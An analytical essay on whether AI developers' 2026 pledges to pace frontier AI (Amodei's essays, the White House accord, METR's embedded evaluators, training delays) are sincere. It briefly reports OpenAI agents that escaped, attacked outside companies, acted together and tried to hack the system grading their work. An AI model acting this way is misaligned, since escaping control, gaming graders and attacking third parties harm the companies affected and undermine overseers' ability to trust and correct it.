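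Deadlines and outside checks seem to help most when they come together. In February 2025 anyone could see whether a company had a framework, and several companies published one that month. OpenAI promised a specific amount of computing power within a set time, but only insiders could see that the company was falling behind, and the public found out after the team was gone. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also assessed their own progress, with similarly poor results.

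Publishing a document takes little effort, however, so companies might have kept the Seoul promise fairly well even without a deadline. Companies may also write precise promises mainly when they expect to keep them easily, in which case precision would be correlated with success without causing it.

Google's list had no exit clause, but Google still withdrew it, citing competition. Anthropic's original policy had a narrow exit clause that let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable ones. In 2026 it rewrote the policy instead of using either clause, and cited competition as one of its reasons. Any company that writes its own pledge can rewrite it, so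 an exit clause mostly affects how early outsiders learn what would lead the company to loosen the pledge.

Anthropic's limits on military use do not fit the pattern well, since they had no deadline and no independent auditor. But they were in a contract, and the other party publicly called for their removal, so Anthropic could not have let them lapse without people noticing.

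## What followed the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September 2026. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work.

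Late that night David Sacks, the White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". Not slowing down wouldn't prove bad faith, because a sincere laboratory may be unable to slow down much by itself. But either company could slow down a little, and both later said they had.

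### What the firms proposed

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Every frontier laboratory would host embedded evaluators, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge whether its models behave as intended.

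His second essay, on 30 November, described a law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, goes through the law's provisions. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and they would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would also examine the models. The government would have to follow a set procedure before blocking a release, a training run or internal use, so that its decisions were not arbitrary or secret.

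During the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a laboratory could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, but it could presumably still sell the model or use it for safety research. Amodei argues that AI already helps with AI research in many mundane ways, such as writing code to filter data, and may soon be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He wants to draw a line somewhere between the two, and an agency could move that line by making the wait substantially longer.

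Amodei also opposed two favours that a company seeking protection might have requested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes, which addresses Sacks's objection about product liability.

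The capability limits in OpenAI's memo of the same day could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Because they set no first limit, nobody can tell when OpenAI would have to act on what sounds like a unilateral promise.

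The table shows which of the main steps a company has taken by itself and which depend on others.

| Step | Who proposed or promised it | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Amodei | Nothing; the first team had started by 15 October |
| A 14-day wait before a new Anthropic model helps to improve later ones | Amodei | Nothing; Anthropic is trying it as an experiment |
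| A delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model | Amodei | Nothing; it runs from November to January |
| Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | The signatories of the White House accord | Action by each company |
| Compulsory risk assessments, tests and evaluators | Amodei | An act of Congress |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier laboratory | Amodei | An act of Congress |
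| Government power to block training or release | Amodei | An act of Congress |
| Shared limits on capability | Altman and Brockman | Agreement among laboratories |
| Coordination with China | Amodei | Both governments |

Even if Congress passed everything on Amodei's list, there might not be enough time for the safety work. He accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate. Amodei still opposes a pause. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows.

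### The White House accord

President Trump rejected limits on AI on 29 September. At the launch of a government chatbot, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Hours later, he met executives of the companies that build AI and announced an agreement, which he signed with them.

The accord's official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the accord covers only systems smarter than people. In news coverage, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it a safety accord for frontier AI, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it a constitution.

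Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although the head of its AI business, Mustafa Suleyman, said two months later that "there is no path forward without regulation".

The accord has no penalty for a company that skips its four steps, which include monitoring models and setting up a board committee. Trump thought the companies' own interests would be enough, because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

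Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between laboratories would reduce the danger. Amodei's essay called for slowing development, but none of the accord's four steps does so. An accord that did would have contradicted what Trump had said earlier that day. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

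### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The clearest change since September is that outside evaluators now work in Anthropic's offices. The first embedded evaluators, a team from METR, had started work by 15 October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

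Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, the process that Amodei's speed limit is meant to restrain. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

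Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor do it. A company protecting a commercial advantage would also withhold this information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Even people who saw the evidence found much of it open to several interpretations.

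SE Gyges had predicted in September that the arrangement would fail. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

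Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Friendships can also bias people, and a ban on shareholding doesn't prevent that. But METR's November assessment opened with a description of what Anthropic had removed, which is some evidence against the view that METR simply defers to Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed in advance that METR could do this. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The evaluators can tell the public that something is wrong, but they cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic could ask them to leave.

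Outsiders can follow Anthropic's arrangements in some detail, but it is less clear how far the other signatories have gone. Altman matched the promise of evaluators in September.

### What the delays were worth

Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

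Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland is less impressed. In his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic's researchers can keep working while they wait to start the training run, so the company can lose six weeks in a commercial race without the technology arriving much later.

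In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait would do more good, although it attracted fewer headlines. If the company applied it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland warns that all these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

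The 14-day promise applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic will presumably decide which models do. The wait covers only research meant to improve future models' capabilities, but safety research often improves them too. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems might be able to tell whether the company was following the rule, but the public could not.

People who wanted to believe in the six-week delay had trouble checking it too. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next few weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pretence that large. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number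 of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. That could be the bigger sacrifice, since good researchers are scarce, but the company can move them back.

Protecting model weights from theft is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, so the delay is weaker evidence of public spirit than one taken only to study a model's dangers. On 30 November the delay was also still largely a promise, since training was due to begin in January.

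Anthropic has also held back finished models. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei defended the company's record in October by saying it had kept Mythos back for four months. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the November essay went further, announcing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the danger Amodei's speed limit addresses.

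OpenAI took comparable steps. Besides the September pause that followed an agent's escape, it halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had been reacting to specific problems, which makes its concern easy to believe but is weak evidence of whether it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay, if it was real, is better evidence of that.

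Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI has not gone public, but not that safety is the reason, since companies also postpone share sales when they expect a disappointing price.

### New models kept arriving

The laboratories continued to release better models during the autumn despite these steps. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that Fable scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 had scored about 21%. Three weeks after the announcement, Amodei disclosed the pause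 in releases.

Google moved even faster, releasing Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). By then the research group Epoch AI had also published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These releases do not break any promise. Pacing never meant stopping, and Amodei wrote in September that progress would still seem fast. Hassabis had endorsed a direction without committing Google to anything. A laboratory can also release small improvements often while slowing its largest projects, though Anthropic's results are hard to describe as a small improvement.

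On 20 November, METR estimated the overall pace of improvement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The paper measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30% in six weeks and about 65% in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays.

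The estimate shows how much a short delay would have to overcome. It is much weaker evidence of whether the laboratories are keeping their promises, because they had probably trained most of the models it covers before anyone promised to slow down. Any effect of the promises on the trend should appear in 2027.

### What the timing suggests

Critics saw several reasons to distrust the September announcements. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes. Communities across the country opposed new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought that putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms".

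These suspicions can be partly tested against the second round of announcements. Amodei and Altman returned with more detailed proposals four weeks after the 3 November elections, when they could have gone quiet if they had only wanted to get through the vote. Anthropic's shares had started trading less than two weeks before the second essay, so it could not have raised the price at which the company first sold them. The essay could still affect the market price, and it came too late to appear in the prospectus that investors had relied on.

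This test does not rule out the suspicion that the companies wanted to influence a law. By the end of November, Democrats were about to take control of Congress, which made both a strict law and a ban more plausible. Even a government power to block training looks moderate compared with a ban.

Opposition to data centres explains the accord better than the essays do. At the White House, Trump said the executives had also agreed to support local schools and reduce energy costs where they build. Those promises address the complaints of people who live near data centres, whose electricity bills would not fall if AI companies faced limits on using their own models for research.

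The companies point to what happened inside their laboratories. Amodei said the faster progress that worried him began around the summer. He added that the OpenAI agents behind the attacks on outside companies had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. On the day of the second essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

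These events could have changed a sincere executive's mind during the summer of 2026. They would also have frightened voters and legislators, giving an insincere executive a reason to speak at the same time. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the executives were sincere.

### The price of warning people

Public warnings have exposed the companies to at least one serious lawsuit. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to apply California's laws against unfair business practices and block further development of the most advanced models. To show the danger, they cited company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

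Amodei and Altman repeated their warnings eighteen days later, knowing that opposing lawyers would read them. A firm that issued warnings only for publicity would have had a good reason to stop. Repeating them probably added little legal risk, though, because both men had already said plenty that a lawyer could quote. Meta has warned people much less and is also a defendant, so staying quiet would not have kept a company out of court.

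The effect on customers is harder to see, since businesses seldom announce that an executive frightened them into choosing another supplier. Altman seemed to be thinking of public fear when he told CNBC that OpenAI needed confident safety cases "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". But to reassure people that it is being careful, a company usually has to tell them first why care is necessary.

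### The five questions applied

Five questions can help to separate the motives for each commitment: what it costs the firm, whether it lasts, whom it burdens, whether the firm supports a bill, and whether the commitment can be checked. By early December, less than three months had passed since the calls, so the answers about whether commitments last are provisional.

| Commitment | What did it cost? | Has it lasted? | Who bears the burden? | Support for a bill | Can outsiders check? |
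|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | Since October | Anthropic | Wants a law requiring them everywhere | Partly, after redactions |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Perhaps a few weeks' progress | Too new to tell | Anthropic | Wants 60 to 90 days for everyone | Only through evaluators |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Up to six weeks of its lead | Due to run into January | Anthropic | Wants a government power to block training | Hardly |
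| The White House accord | Little, where firms already did the same | Too early to tell | Its six signatories | Allows for a later law | Through auditors |
| OpenAI's pauses | A "real competitive cost", by its own account | Temporary by design | OpenAI | No particular bill | Hardly |
| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Delayed access to investors' money | Through 2026 so far | OpenAI and its shareholders | None needed | Yes, except for the reason |
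| OpenAI's shared limits | Nothing yet | Not yet in force | Any laboratory near a limit | No particular bill | Not while the scores come from private code |

The accord looks most like an attempt to forestall a law. It has no penalties and placed little burden on the companies, and the president who signed it had just ruled out restrictions. But its text allows for later legislation, and a sincere company could have signed it because it was better than nothing. Anthropic also brought in evaluators and then asked for a law that would go much further.

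Anthropic's commitments fit the sincere explanation better than the idea that it wanted to forestall a strict law, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to outline one. They do not rule out a wish to burden rivals, since Anthropic can already afford evaluators and audits, and a law would make others pay for them too. Amodei's refusal to ask for protection from state laws or lawsuits counts against a purely selfish plan, because either protection would have been worth money to Anthropic.

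Support for actual bills is the weakest part of the evidence so far. Mowshowitz lists three that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. All three are meant to restrain China's AI industry, so his support for them doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept limits on itself. Amodei has published principles for such limits, but a company can endorse a principle and then oppose the clause that applies it.

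OpenAI is harder to classify. Its pauses were probably expensive, but they followed particular failures, and under its proposal for shared limits it would not have to do anything until other laboratories agree. It could make the proposal more convincing by naming a first limit for its own models and letting outsiders verify its scores.

By the end of November, Anthropic had met part of Sacks's dare without waiting for the government. Sacks still called its plan regulatory capture. He also objected that the proposed law would burden small developers, and voluntary restraint could not address that objection.
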